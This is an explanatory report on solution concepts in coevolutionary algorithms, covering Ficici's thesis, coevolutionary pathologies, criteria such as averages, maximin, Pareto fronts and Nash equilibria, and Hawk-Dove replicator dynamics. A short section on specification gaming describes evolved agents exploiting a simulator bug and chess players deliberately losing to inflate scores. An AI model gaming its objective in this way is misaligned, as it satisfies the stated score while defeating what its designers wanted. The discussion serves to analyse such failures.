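# Solution concepts in coevolutionary algorithms and how they diverge from designers' goals

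## What coevolution is and what a solution concept is

A coevolutionary algorithm is a search method in which possible solutions to a problem interact with one another, or with test cases, while all of them evolve. Each one's score depends on how those interactions turn out. Researchers have used such algorithms to evolve game players, robot controllers and sorting procedures, often in settings where nobody can write down a formula for quality in advance. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a handbook chapter by Popovici, Bucci, Wiegand and de Jong, traces the field's difficulties to the lack of an explicit measure of quality, which makes it hard to judge whether an algorithm is making progress at all.

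It is also hard to say what a coevolutionary algorithm is searching for. A solution concept is a criterion for what counts as a solution. In 2004 the computer scientist Sevan Ficici argued that every coevolutionary algorithm has one built in, whether or not its designer chose it, and that many of the method's well-known failures happen because the built-in concept doesn't match the designer's goal.

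### From evolution to coevolution

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of individuals, usually random ones. Each individual encodes a possible answer, such as a list of numbers, a short program or the connection weights of a neural network. A fitness function, which the designer writes beforehand, gives each individual a score. Selection then picks parents, favouring those with high scores. The program copies the parents with small random changes (mutation) and often splices parts of two parents together (crossover). The offspring replace some or all of the old population, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of generations. If the task is to find a short delivery route, fitness depends only on the route's length, with shorter routes scoring higher, so a route of 40 kilometres gets the same score in generation 500 as in generation 1.

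Coevolution keeps this loop and replaces the fitness function. *Co-optimization* (Service, 2008) describes the replacement as an interaction function, which takes one individual from each population and returns the outcome of their meeting. For chess, the function only has to return the winner, so the designer no longer needs to know what good chess looks like.

Coevolution became famous through its use on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps that sort any list of a given length. Networks with fewer comparisons are better. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, recounts how Danny Hillis first evolved networks for sixteen elements against randomly generated lists and got stuck at 64 comparisons, when the best known network had 60. One cause was local optima, answers that no small change improves. Another was that after a few generations almost every network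 could sort almost every random list, so most tests no longer helped tell better networks from worse ones. Hillis then let the lists evolve too, rewarding those that networks failed to sort. The new system found a network with 61 comparisons.

That is one success on one problem. Yo and de Jong (2007), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, ran a more controlled comparison on a task small enough to test exhaustively. Their candidates were update rules for a row of nine cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a good rule correctly identifies the majority value. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm tested every rule on all 512 possible starting rows, while the coevolutionary versions used an evolving set of 64. For the same total number of rule-on-row trials, all four coevolutionary versions found better rules, with the clearest lead early on. Each set-up ran only ten times, and the advantage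 is only in the number of trials needed, but reducing that number is the usual reason for letting tests evolve.

### One generation, step by step

Suppose one population consists of candidates (possible answers) and another of tests (the cases or opponents that challenge them). In this invented example, four candidates, A to D, face four tests. A 1 means the candidate passes the test, and a 0 means it fails.

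| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Candidate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Test's score | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | |

The scores follow the simplest of the schemes that Yo and de Jong compare. A candidate's fitness is the share of tests that it passes, and a test's fitness is the share of candidates that fail it. Test 1, which everyone passes, scores 0, and tests 3 and 4 score highest.

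In this example, selection keeps the better half of each population. Candidate A survives, and B and C tie for the remaining place, which B gets by a coin toss. Tests 3 and 4 also survive. Mutated copies of the survivors fill the empty places, and the next generation begins.

When only the survivors are scored against one another, without the new copies, A passes test 3 and fails test 4. Its score drops from 0.75 to 0.50, although A has not changed. B's score drops to zero. Candidate C was the only one that could pass test 4, and a coin toss removed it from the population. Test 4 now defeats every candidate and scores 1.0, while test 3 scores 0.50. Yet test 3 is the useful one, since it still separates A from B. If copies of test 4 take over, every candidate will score zero and selection among them will be random.

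Coevolution researchers call the score a candidate receives during evolution its subjective fitness, because it depends on which other individuals are present. In Yo and de Jong's experiment, objective fitness was the share of all 512 tests that a candidate passed. They tracked the correlation between the two and found that in single runs it could turn negative for some generations, meaning that the algorithm tended to score better candidates lower.

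### Rivals, partners and tests

Textbooks usually divide the field into competitive and cooperative coevolution. In competitive coevolution, according to *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015), an advantage for one population is a disadvantage for the others, and designers hope for an arms race. In cooperative coevolution, each population holds one part of an answer. The algorithm combines representatives from each population into a complete answer, scores it, and uses that score to evaluate the parts. *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems*, a textbook chapter on evolving neural networks, gives an example in which three predators, each from a separate population, had to catch a prey that ran exactly as fast as they did, in a world whose edges wrapped around. The only reward was for the team's captures. Two predators evolved into chasers and the third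 into a blocker that stood still and waited for the prey to arrive.

A second pair of terms sorts problems by what the individuals represent. *Test-Based Coevolution* (2017), an entry in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining, defines individuals in test-based coevolution as either complete solutions or tests of them. In compositional coevolution, covered by *Compositional Coevolution* (2017) in the same encyclopedia, individuals are components that need partners before anyone can score them. According to both entries, test-based coevolution corresponds closely but not exactly to competitive coevolution, and compositional to cooperative. The newer terms suit this report better because they make clear which individuals are meant to be the solution. Hillis, for example, wanted a sorting network and used the lists only to test candidates, so he could discard the lists at the end.

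In a single population of checkers players, each player is a candidate when it is being scored and a test when its opponent is. This kind of coevolution produced *Blondie24*, a program whose neural networks evolved to play checkers at expert level without built-in expert knowledge. The form a solution should take is less obvious here. It might be the single best player, a varied group of players, or a rule for switching unpredictably between styles.

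### What counts as a solution

The entry *Solution Concept*, in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning (2010), defines the term as a criterion that determines which locations in the search space are solutions. It distinguishes two kinds of solution concept, which a designer can easily confuse. The implemented solution concept is the one the algorithm embodies, which the entry describes as the set of individuals to which the algorithm can converge. The intended solution concept is the one the designer has in mind. The entry advises checking that the two correspond.

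Service adds that a solution concept both fixes the form of an answer and divides everything of that form into solutions and non-solutions. The form may be a single individual, a combination of parts, a set, or a probability distribution over behaviours. Let g(c, t) be the payoff when candidate c meets test t, and let K be the collection of all possible answers of the chosen form. A solution concept takes the whole table of payoffs g as input, whether or not those payoffs are sensible, and returns a subset S of K.

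The choice of solution concept changes the answer in the small table. If a solution is the candidate with the highest average score, A is the only one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates for which no other candidate does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. If that is the solution, the answer is A and C, since C passes a test that A fails. B belongs to neither answer, because A passes every test that B passes and at least one more. Yet the selection step kept B and lost C. That step would not match the goal of a designer who wanted the Pareto front, and the program would not report an error.

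The algorithm never has the full table, only the rows and columns it has generated so far, a complication Service treats under the heading of context. Suppose the goal is a candidate that passes every test. A qualifies while only tests 1 to 3 exist, but no longer qualifies once test 4 is generated. The criterion was right and the algorithm applied it correctly, but it did not yet have the column for test 4. This error needs a different fix from a badly chosen criterion, though from outside both look like an algorithm that has settled on the wrong answer.

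### The pathologies and Ficici's thesis

Coevolution fails in a handful of recurrent ways, which the literature calls pathologies.

- Cycling: the populations run through the same strategies again and again, as in endless rock-paper-scissors, and short-term gains add up to no long-term progress.
- Forgetting: a population loses an ability that it once had, typically because no current opponent rewards it.
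- Disengagement, or loss of gradient: one population outclasses the other so thoroughly that score differences disappear and selection has nothing to act on.
- Over-specialisation: candidates get better at some of the skills that the problem demands and neglect the rest.
- Mediocre stable states: the system settles into a poor arrangement and stays there.

Cartlidge illustrates over-specialisation with two imaginary populations of tennis players. One has slow reactions, so the other learns to hit harder and harder, at the expense of accuracy and stamina. Its players become champions against these opponents but would lose to an ordinary all-round player. The problems are still current. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), a proposal for stabilising coevolution, begins its survey of earlier work with them.

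Most researchers dealt with these failures one at a time and devised a remedy for each. Ficici treated them as a group in his doctoral dissertation at Brandeis University, *Solution Concepts in Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2004). He argues that every coevolutionary algorithm implements some solution concept, by design or by accident, and optimises according to it. He attributes the pathologies to one underlying problem, a lack of rigour about solution concepts. When results disappoint, he argues, the algorithm often implements a different concept from the one the goal requires. Bucci, who also worked on coevolution at Brandeis, credits Ficici with bringing forward an idea that helped clarify what these algorithms do.

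If the implemented concept is just the set of individuals to which the algorithm can converge, then any algorithm that converges has one, and the first part is close to true by definition. An algorithm that cycles forever is an awkward case, since it converges to nothing. The second part deserves more scrutiny because it is a claim about causes and could be false.

Rock-paper-scissors shows both the appeal and the difficulty of Ficici's thesis. If a designer is looking for one strategy that beats all others, the population will cycle, because no such strategy exists. If the designer accepts a mixture of strategies instead, there is a solution, which is to play each move a third of the time. This supports Ficici, since the problem was the criterion. But choosing the right criterion does not guarantee that the population will reach the solution. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* notes, drawing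 on evolutionary game theory, that in strictly competitive games with circular dominance the shares of the strategies can keep cycling without ever settling. One could reply that such an algorithm does not really implement the mixture as its solution concept. That may be true, but if every failure counts as proof of a mismatch, the thesis no longer explains any of them.

Other accounts give different causes. According to *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), a paper on disengagement, features of the problem make particular failures more likely. Circular dominance can lead to cycling, multiple objectives to over-specialisation, and a built-in advantage for one side to disengagement. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) stresses noise, because any ranking from a limited set of encounters is only an estimate. Service likewise lists inaccurate evaluation among the pathologies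 and observes that it can cause both cycling and over-specialisation. He also reports a theoretical result that limits the mismatch thesis. Some solution concepts are not monotonic, so even when an algorithm implements them correctly, its reported solution can get worse as it discovers more candidates and tests. With these concepts, some of the pathologies are to be expected even without a mismatch.

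### Wrong target, or gaming?

Another possible explanation for a failure is specification gaming, a term from AI safety for behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving what the designer wanted. A typical example is a simulated robot that gains speed from an error in the simulator's physics. Taken broadly, the definition also covers a candidate that satisfies a badly chosen solution concept, but the two faults lie in different places. In the robot's case the payoffs themselves are wrong, so averaging them, taking the worst of them or computing a Pareto front will not help. When the solution concept is badly chosen, the individual payoffs are correct but the rule for combining them selects the wrong candidates.

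One of Cartlidge's examples is a fairly clear case of a wrong target. A population of predictors has to guess coin tosses from a population of generators, and the designer wants predictors that guess heads and tails at random. Instead, some predictors always guess heads and the rest always guess tails. Against a balanced set of generators, every predictor still averages 50%, the same as a random guesser. The payoffs are correct, and the predictors haven't exploited a bug. The average score doesn't distinguish these predictors from random guessers, but scoring each predictor against its worst opponent would, because a heads-only predictor scores zero against a generator that always produces tails.

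His chess example is harder to classify. Two populations play each other, taking turns as white, and fitness is the number of wins. If both sides deliberately lose every game they play as black, each wins half its games without having to learn to play well. This looks like gaming, because the players have found a loophole in the scoring. It could also be a wrong target, since the designer wanted players that were strong against all opponents and the algorithm rewarded wins against current partners. But a player that stopped deliberately losing as black would do no worse and might win a few more games, so the arrangement need not maximize even the algorithm's own score. If it persists anyway, the search may be too weak, perhaps because no small mutation can turn a player that has always lost as black into one that sometimes wins. All three explanations fit the same record of games, but each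 would require a different fix.

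## Stating the goal: which criterion should decide what counts as a solution

If coevolution often fails because the algorithm pursues a different criterion from the designer's, as Ficici argues, the designer first has to write down the intended one. Service gives formal definitions of the main options. Five of them apply when candidates face tests, and they can return five different answers from the same results. (A sixth, the best team, is for cooperative problems.)

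The table below is an invented example. Each number is a candidate's payoff against a test, so higher is better. You can think of the candidates as game-playing programs and the tests as their opponents.

| Candidate | t1 | t2 | t3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.67 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 9 | 3.33 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 |

As before, g(c, t) is the payoff of candidate c on test t, and S is the set of solutions. X is the set of candidates and T is the set of tests.

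### Best on every test at once

The most demanding criterion is simultaneous maximisation:

S = {c in X : g(c, t) ≥ g(c′, t) for every c′ in X and every t in T}

A candidate is a solution if no other candidate scores higher on any test. A has the top score on t1 and t2, but C has the top score on t3, so S is empty.

This goal is sensible when the designer has reason to think that a perfect answer exists, as with sorting networks, where a correct network sorts every list. Checking is simple but laborious, because the designer has to run every candidate on every test and compare the scores on each test. For networks with 16 inputs, the 65,536 lists of zeros and ones are enough, because a network that sorts all of those sorts every list. But every correct network then counts as a solution, however many comparisons it uses, so a designer who wants few comparisons needs a separate rule for that.

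Service says that in many real problems no candidate is best on all tests. In *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, de Jong (2004) says that an algorithm that assumes otherwise can stall. His example is an earlier method by Rosin, which looks for a first-player strategy that beats every second-player strategy in its store, then does the same for the second player, and so on. If the game involves trade-offs, the method can find one good strategy and the tests it passes, then make no further progress because every alternative does worse on some test. A stronger search would not help, because the problem is the criterion, as it is when looking for the single best move in rock-paper-scissors.

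### The highest average

Maximum expected utility replaces "best on every test" with "best on average":

S = {c in X : E[g(c, t)] ≥ E[g(c′, t)] for every c′ in X}

Here E[g(c, t)] is the sum of q(t) · g(c, t) over all tests, where q(t) is the probability of meeting test t. If all tests are equally likely, this is the plain average, and A has the highest score, 6.67. If candidates can also only pass or fail each test, ranking them by this average is the same as ranking them by the number of tests they pass.

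The average suits a candidate that will have many encounters, where a gain in one makes up for a loss in another. A program that plays thousands of strangers online is a typical case. Chong, Tiňo and Yao have this kind of goal when they look for game strategies that do well against many opponents, including ones that did not appear during learning.

Estimating the average also takes relatively few tests. A random sample of 100 pass-or-fail tests gives a candidate's pass rate with a standard error of at most five percentage points, however many tests exist. That may be partly why this criterion is, according to Service, among the most common in the literature.

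One objection is that a good average hides A's score of zero on t3. Another is that somebody has to choose q, and that choice can determine the winner.

### The best worst case

Under the best-worst-case criterion, or maximin, each candidate's score is its lowest payoff:

S = {c in X : min over t of g(c, t) ≥ min over t of g(c′, t) for every c′ in X}

B is the solution, with a worst payoff of 4. D's is 3, and A and C both have a worst payoff of 0.

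This criterion is appropriate when an adversary can study the candidate before picking the test, or when a single failure would be disastrous. It has clear appeal in Service's own case study, which is about protecting an electric power grid against damaging faults.

The worst test is hard to find. A random sample gives a reasonable estimate of the average payoff, but the lowest payoff in the sample can only equal or exceed the true minimum. If one test in a million makes a candidate's payoff collapse, a sample of 100 will almost certainly miss it. In practice, each candidate needs its own search for the test on which it scores lowest.

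Under maximin, also, only a candidate's lowest payoff counts, so a candidate with payoffs of 10, 10 and 3.9 would lose to B. If the designer adds a test on which every candidate scores 0, all four candidates tie.

### The Pareto front

One candidate dominates another by matching it on every test and beating it on at least one. In these terms, the Pareto front is the set of candidates that nothing dominates:

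S = {c in X : no c′ in X dominates c}

B dominates D, since 4 beats 3 on every test. Nobody dominates A, B or C, so the front consists of those three.

The front is useful to a designer who wants to see the options before deciding how to trade one test off against another. To compute it, a program has to compare every pair of candidates on every test. For 1,000 candidates that means almost 500,000 pairs, which is manageable if the tests are few and quick to run.

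The main problem is that the front can be very large. A candidate with the sole top score on any one test stays on the front no matter how badly it does on the others. C is close to that extreme, with payoffs of 0 and 1 on the other two tests. Someone who needs one program to install also still has to choose it from the front.

### Nash equilibrium

The last criterion, Nash equilibrium, comes from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. These strategies can be mixed, meaning that each is a probability distribution, such as "use A half the time and C half the time".

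In the table, suppose that the tester's payoff is the negative of the candidate's. Game theorists call such a game zero-sum. Let G(p, q) be the expected payoff when a candidate drawn from the mixture p meets a test drawn from the mixture q. Then (p\*, q\*) is an equilibrium if

G(p, q\*) ≤ G(p\*, q\*) ≤ G(p\*, q) for every p and every q.

To find it here, let the candidate's side play A with probability p and C the rest of the time. Its expected payoff is 10p against t1, 9p + 1 against t2 and 9(1 − p) against t3. A tester who wants to hurt this mixture will never prefer t2, because 9p + 1 is at least as large as 10p. The mixture is safest where the other two payoffs are equal:

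10p = 9(1 − p), so p = 9/19

The candidate's side therefore plays A with probability 9/19 and C with probability 10/19, and averages 90/19, or about 4.74. The tester's best reply is t1 with probability 9/19 and t3 with probability 10/19. Against that mix, A and C both average 4.74, while B gets 4 and D gets 3, so neither side gains by switching.

The mixture of A and C guarantees 4.74, which is better than B's 4, but only if the tester commits to a test before learning whether A or C will play. A tester who knows which one will play can choose a test on which it scores zero. The guarantee is also only an average. Against t1, the mixture earns 10 a little less than half the time and nothing otherwise.

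Poker meets both conditions fairly well, since players hide their intentions and play many hands. *Coevolutionary Nash in Poker Games* (Oliehoek, Vlassis and de Jong, 2005) looks for secure mixed policies of this kind by coevolving pure policies for both players against each other.

Standard linear programming quickly finds an equilibrium for a zero-sum table that fits in a computer's memory, but the full table for a real game is usually far too large. In games that are not zero-sum, no known method is fast in general, and there may be several equilibria of very different quality. Suppose two players earn 5 each if both choose X, 1 each if both choose Y, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing Y is an equilibrium, although both players would prefer the equilibrium at X. De Jong makes this objection in general terms, but he also sees an advantage in Nash equilibrium because the set of candidates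 it uses can be much smaller than the Pareto front.

### Counting the same test three times

Suppose the collection of tests contains t3 three times, so that there are five tests in all. The averages become:

- A: (10 + 10 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 4
- B: (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 4
- C: (0 + 1 + 9 + 9 + 9) / 5 = 5.6
- D: (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 5 = 3

C has moved from a distant third to a clear first, although no candidate has changed and no new kind of test has appeared. With only two copies of t3, A would still lead, 5 to 4.75. If t1 and t2 stay equally common, A loses the lead when t3 makes up just over 51% of encounters.

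Coevolution routinely duplicates tests because successful tests reproduce. If an algorithm averages over the current test population, this reproduction keeps changing the distribution q, and therefore the algorithm's target. If a designer specifies "highest average" without naming a distribution, the test population determines that part of the goal.

The other four criteria give the same answers as before. Copies of a test can't change a candidate's lowest payoff, its top scores, or which other candidates it dominates. In the Nash calculation, the tester divides the probability of t3 among its copies, so the value stays at 4.74.

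Nash equilibrium still depends on how the designer sets up the scoring. If t3's scores were ten times as large, with 90 for C and 40 for B, the equilibrium would play A nine times out of ten, and the average would favour C even with a single copy of t3. Only simultaneous maximisation and the Pareto front are sure to give the same result after such a change, because they compare candidates within one test at a time. When the tests measure different things, such as speed and accuracy, choosing how to weight them against each other is a separate decision.

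No distribution of tests would make B the winner on average. The equilibrium mixture of A and C earns at least 4.74 against every test, so under any distribution at least one of A and C must average more than B's 4. A designer who wants B therefore has to use a different criterion or change the payoffs.

### The case for averages, and what averaging loses

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, defend expected utility on practical grounds. They evolved simulated predator robots to touch their prey as quickly as possible, and prey robots to escape for as long as possible. The researchers wanted robots that performed well against all possible opponents. They argue that Nash solutions do not necessarily perform well, and that the Pareto approach works only for deterministic problems and often needs more objectives than a search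 can handle.

The table supports their point about Nash solutions, at least when the opponents don't adapt. Against a uniform mix of the three tests, the equilibrium mixture averages 4.91, well below A's 6.67. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time earns nothing on average against someone who always plays rock, while paper would win every round. But if the opponents can learn that they will only face A, they can use t3 every time, and then A earns nothing.

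The restriction to deterministic problems seems too strong. One can define dominance on the expected payoff for each test and estimate that payoff by repeating the encounter. The main difficulty is that repetition takes computation, and with many tests and few repetitions, a lucky result on any one test can put a poor candidate on the Pareto front.

The objection about the number of objectives is harder to answer. Suppose that payoffs on different tests are independent and never tie. The chance that one given candidate dominates another is then 1/2ᵐ for m tests, or about one in a million for 20 tests. A population of 100 candidates would probably contain no dominated candidate, so all of them would be on the Pareto front and selection would have no basis for choosing among them.

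The goal of doing well against "all possible opponents" also leaves open which opponents to use and how much each result should count. Simione and Nolfi's own algorithm sorts 80 opponents into ten groups, according to which robots do well against them, and trains against the strongest member of each group. In the final ranking, a result against an opponent with a high average score counts for more. These are reasonable ways to avoid training against ten copies of the same opponent, but the ranking is no longer a plain average. One alternative is to generate opponents at random. Simione and Nolfi report that in experiments with the board game Othello this did much worse than a method that kept strong opponents, which they attribute to random opponents never improving.

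Supporters of the Pareto approach object that averaging discards information. De Jong points out that the candidate that solves the most tests may fail some that other candidates solve, and that those candidates may be worth keeping. In the table, C comes third on average but is the only candidate that does really well on t3. If selection removes C, the population loses that ability. A later crossover of A and C might have produced a candidate scoring 10, 10 and 9. Jaśkowski and Krawiec go further in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution* and name the aggregation of outcomes as one reason for pathologies such as cycling and over-specialisation. But their experiments compare three archive methods on an artificial problem, so they don't isolate the effect of averaging.

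Yo and de Jong provide more direct evidence. The goal in their majority-value experiment was a high average over all tests, yet the plain average did worst of the four scoring methods they used for selection. Another method gave more credit for passing tests that few candidates pass. In the earlier pass-or-fail example, where C lost a coin toss to B, that method gives C 0.45 and B 0.27, so C survives. The best of the four combined the plain average with a score for separating individuals in the other population, and gave extra credit for separations that few others make. The experiment was small, and its extremely small p-values deserve little weight because they come from comparing successive generations, which are not independent.

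If that result holds more widely, the two sides disagree less than it seems. A designer can want the highest average in the end and still use more than the average to decide which candidates survive during the search.

### Treating each test as an objective

The Pareto approach comes from multi-objective optimisation, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with several goals at once, such as making a car both cheap and safe. Engineers often look for the designs that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another, rather than adding the goals together.

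In 2001 two pairs of researchers applied this to coevolution. Ficici and Jordan Pollack treated the other individuals an agent meets as objectives to optimise. Noble and Watson (2001), in *Pareto coevolution*, used performance against each coevolved opponent in a game as a separate dimension for selection. A candidate's result is a list of payoffs, one per test, and selection favours candidates whose lists are not dominated by any other candidate's. The designer doesn't have to name the objectives in advance, because each new test adds one.

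Rock-paper-scissors shows what this does to a game with no best move. Give a win 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1:

| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Each strategy has the top score in one column, so none dominates another. In the slides *Order-theoretic Analysis of Coevolution Problems*, under the heading *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates*, Bucci proposes that the solution is the set of all candidates that nothing else surpasses, which here means rock, paper and scissors together.

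The set of all three is a good answer for a designer who worries about forgetting, since an opponent could exploit the loss of any one. But it is incomplete for someone who has to play the game, because it lacks the Nash equilibrium's instruction to play each move a third of the time.

But the front doesn't always contain every strategy in a circular game. In one variant of rock-paper-scissors, players can also choose a well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. The well never does worse than rock and sometimes does better, so rock drops off the front. Paper, scissors and the well remain, and they still beat one another in a circle.

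### Finding the few skills behind many tests

Real games have far too many opponents to use each one as an objective. Jaśkowski and Krawiec cite the number of possible chess strategies as an example. But many opponents may test the same skill at different levels of difficulty, in which case a program can order them along a single axis and treat that axis as one objective.

Their definition applies to pass-or-fail tests. Test u is no harder than test v if every candidate that fails u also fails v. An axis is a sequence of tests in order of difficulty, and a candidate's position on it is the hardest test it passes. The set of axes is correct if, for any two candidates, the first does at least as well as the second on every original test exactly when its position is at least as high on every axis.

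The earlier pass-or-fail example has such a structure. Tests 2 and 3 form one axis because C and D, which fail test 2, also fail test 3, along with B. Test 4 needs its own axis because A passes test 3 and fails test 4, while C does the reverse. Test 1 adds nothing because all four pass it. If we count the tests passed on each axis, A is at (2, 0), B at (1, 0), C at (0, 1) and D at (0, 0). This reduces the four tests to two objectives, and A and C are still the Pareto front.

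De Jong and Bucci worked through a larger example with Nim, a game in which players take turns removing sticks from piles. Jaśkowski and Krawiec retell it with one pile of one stick and another of three. This version has 144 strategies, but merging those that always produce the same results leaves six for the first player and nine for the second. With the first player's strategies as candidates and the second player's as tests, the nine tests reduce to two axes. One consists of t9, t8 and t2, in order of increasing difficulty, and the other of t4 alone. The candidate s6, for instance, passes t9 and t8 but fails t2 and t4, so it is two steps along the first axis and at the start of the second.

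This partially answers Simione and Nolfi's objection. If a game has only a few underlying skills, Pareto selection can work with those and avoid the problem of everyone being on the front. But the Nim calculation starts from the complete table of outcomes, which a coevolutionary algorithm doesn't have. The quick procedure that Jaśkowski and Krawiec use in their algorithm also doesn't always find the smallest set of axes. On the same Nim table, the grouping it relies on produces three axes. They claim only that some problems have this kind of structure. Whether chess or a robot chase reduces to a few axes is an open question, and a calculated axis need not match any skill a human player would recognise.

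### Questions to settle before choosing

The choice of criterion depends mostly on how someone will use the result, so a designer can settle much of it before writing any code.

The choice of criterion depends on which opponents the result will face. If the designer can describe them and how common each kind is, a natural goal is the highest average score over that distribution. The distribution should come from the expected use, since the tests in the population may be very different. If the opponents will adapt, the choice also depends on what they can observe. When they can see exactly which candidate they are facing, the best worst case is the appropriate goal. If they can learn the overall mixture of candidates but can't predict the next draw, a Nash equilibrium gives a better guarantee.

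The choice between A and B can depend on how often the solution will face the tests. Over 1,000 meetings with the three tests in equal proportion, A would collect about 6,670 points and B 4,000, and A's many zeros would hardly matter. In a single meeting, no other scores can offset a zero, so A's one-in-three chance of scoring zero may be unacceptable.

If one bad loss matters, the designer can switch to the best worst case, or keep the average and change the payoffs. Suppose that a zero in the table stands for a crash, and the designer rescores it as −100. A's average falls to −26.7 and C's to −30, so B wins with 4. Rescoring still takes the probability of the loss into account. If t3 came up only once in 1,000 meetings, and t1 and t2 shared the rest, A would average 9.89 despite the penalty and would win again. Under the best worst case, B would win however rare t3 was. This is a reason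 to prefer rescoring when the designer has a believable estimate of t3's frequency, and the best worst case when there is no such estimate or an adversary controls that frequency.

The choice also depends on what form of answer the user can accept. A mixture won't work if the rules require one fixed program, and a Pareto front is only useful if someone is available to choose from it. Yo and de Jong note that archive methods exist for the highest average, the Pareto front and Nash equilibrium, though without any bound on how long they take to get close. A designer who can't yet answer the other questions may do best to keep the Pareto front and postpone the decision. In the example, that would rule out D and leave A, B and C to choose from once someone knows what the opponents are like.

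## Working out what an algorithm actually pursues

Once the designer has written down a goal, the next job is to find out what the algorithm pursues. The code rarely names a criterion. It has a rule for turning payoffs into scores, another for choosing parents and another for pairing individuals up, and the implemented solution concept depends on how these rules work together. If the game is simple enough, you can work it out with pencil and paper:

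1. Write down how the algorithm combines an individual's payoffs into a score, such as an average, a minimum or a comparison with rivals.
2. Write down how the scores decide who reproduces, and how much.
3. Write down who meets whom, including whether individuals can meet themselves.
4. Find the resting states, which are the population mixes that selection leaves unchanged.
5. Disturb each resting state slightly and see whether the population returns to it. If it does, the state is an attractor.

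The fifth step is easy to forget. A population of identical individuals is always a resting state, because selection has no differences to act on, so one can conclude little from finding a resting state alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* describes two approaches to stability. One defines a stable strategy without referring to how a population changes. The other first specifies the process of change, then applies the ordinary mathematics of stability. The procedure above follows the second approach because that process is what differs between algorithms.

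### Proportional selection and the replicator equation

In Hawk-Dove, a standard test case, two animals compete for a prize worth 4. A hawk fights, while a dove threatens but retreats if attacked. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury worth −6, so each has an expected payoff of (4 − 6)/2 = −1. Two doves get 2 each on average.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
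|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

Let p be the share of hawks, and suppose that everyone plays everyone. A hawk then averages 4 − 5p and a dove 2 − 2p. Hawks score higher than doves until p reaches two-thirds, where the scores balance, and lower beyond that. *Complex Co-Evolutionary Dynamics* (Tiňo, Chong and Yao, 2012) gives the general balance point as the prize divided by the cost, whenever the cost is larger. If you read the population as a mixed strategy, this balance point is a Nash equilibrium.

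Whether a population gets there depends on the selection rule. Under fitness-proportional selection, an individual's expected number of offspring is proportional to its score. The usual mathematical model of this is the replicator equation:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here pᵢ is strategy i's share of the population and f̄ is the population's average score. Strategy i's own score, fᵢ, is its expected payoff against an opponent drawn at random from the population, as *Purely competitive evolutionary dynamics for games* (2012) explains. A strategy's share therefore grows when it scores above the current average and shrinks when it scores below.

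An algorithm that works in separate generations uses a stepwise version. If w_H and w_D are the scores of hawks and doves, the next share of hawks is

p′ = p · w_H / (p · w_H + (1 − p) · w_D)

The scores can't be negative here, so the programmer adds a constant to all of them. With 2 added, a population of 60% hawks goes to 61.6%, then to 62.9%, and keeps rising towards the equilibrium of 66.7%. Close to the equilibrium, the gap shrinks by about a quarter per generation. A population that starts with too many hawks falls towards the equilibrium in the same way, so the equilibrium is an attractor. A population of all hawks or all doves also stays as it is, but neither is an attractor, because a few individuals of the other type would multiply.

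### An average over whom?

This algorithm scores individuals by average payoff, but it doesn't search for maximum expected utility, at least not over any fixed set of tests. If opponents are equally likely to be hawks or doves, a hawk averages 1.5 and a dove 1, so hawk is the best choice. Proportional selection stops at two-thirds hawks instead, because the opponents come from the population and become more hawkish as hawks spread.

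The algorithm doesn't maximise the population's average score either. That average is 2 − 3p², which is 2 when everyone is a dove and 0.67 at the equilibrium. If a few hawks enter a population of doves, selection favours the higher scorers in every generation, but everyone's score ends up two-thirds lower.

A designer who wants the highest average score over a particular distribution of opponents can get it by drawing the tests from that distribution and keeping them fixed. Each strategy's score then stays the same however the population changes. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) calls this constant selection. If the fixed tests were equal numbers of hawks and doves, hawks would take over the whole population.

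### Changing only the selection rule

A variant of the algorithm could keep the same game, averages and pairings and change only how parents are chosen. It would sort the population by score, discard the bottom half and make two copies of each individual in the top half.

At 60% hawks, a hawk scores 1.0 and a dove 0.8. The hawks score higher and make up more than half of the population, so they fill the top half, and the next generation is 100% hawks. The difference in scores is small, but its size doesn't matter under this rule.

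In the all-hawk population everyone scores −1, and a single dove would score 0. Suppose 1% of the population are doves. They all survive, and their share doubles each generation to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. The equilibrium share of doves is 33.3%, so at 32% they still score slightly higher than hawks, and their share doubles again to 64%. Hawks now score higher, so their share doubles from 36% to 72%, which leaves 28% doves. The dove share then moves to 56%, 12%, 24% and 48%. At 48%, hawks score higher and make up 52% of the population, so the next generation is all hawks. The cycle takes twelve generations and starts over if mutation restores the 1% of doves.

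Almost every starting mix ends in the same place under this rule. Exceptions include a population that starts with exactly one-seventh doves, which cycles forever through one-seventh, two-sevenths and four-sevenths.

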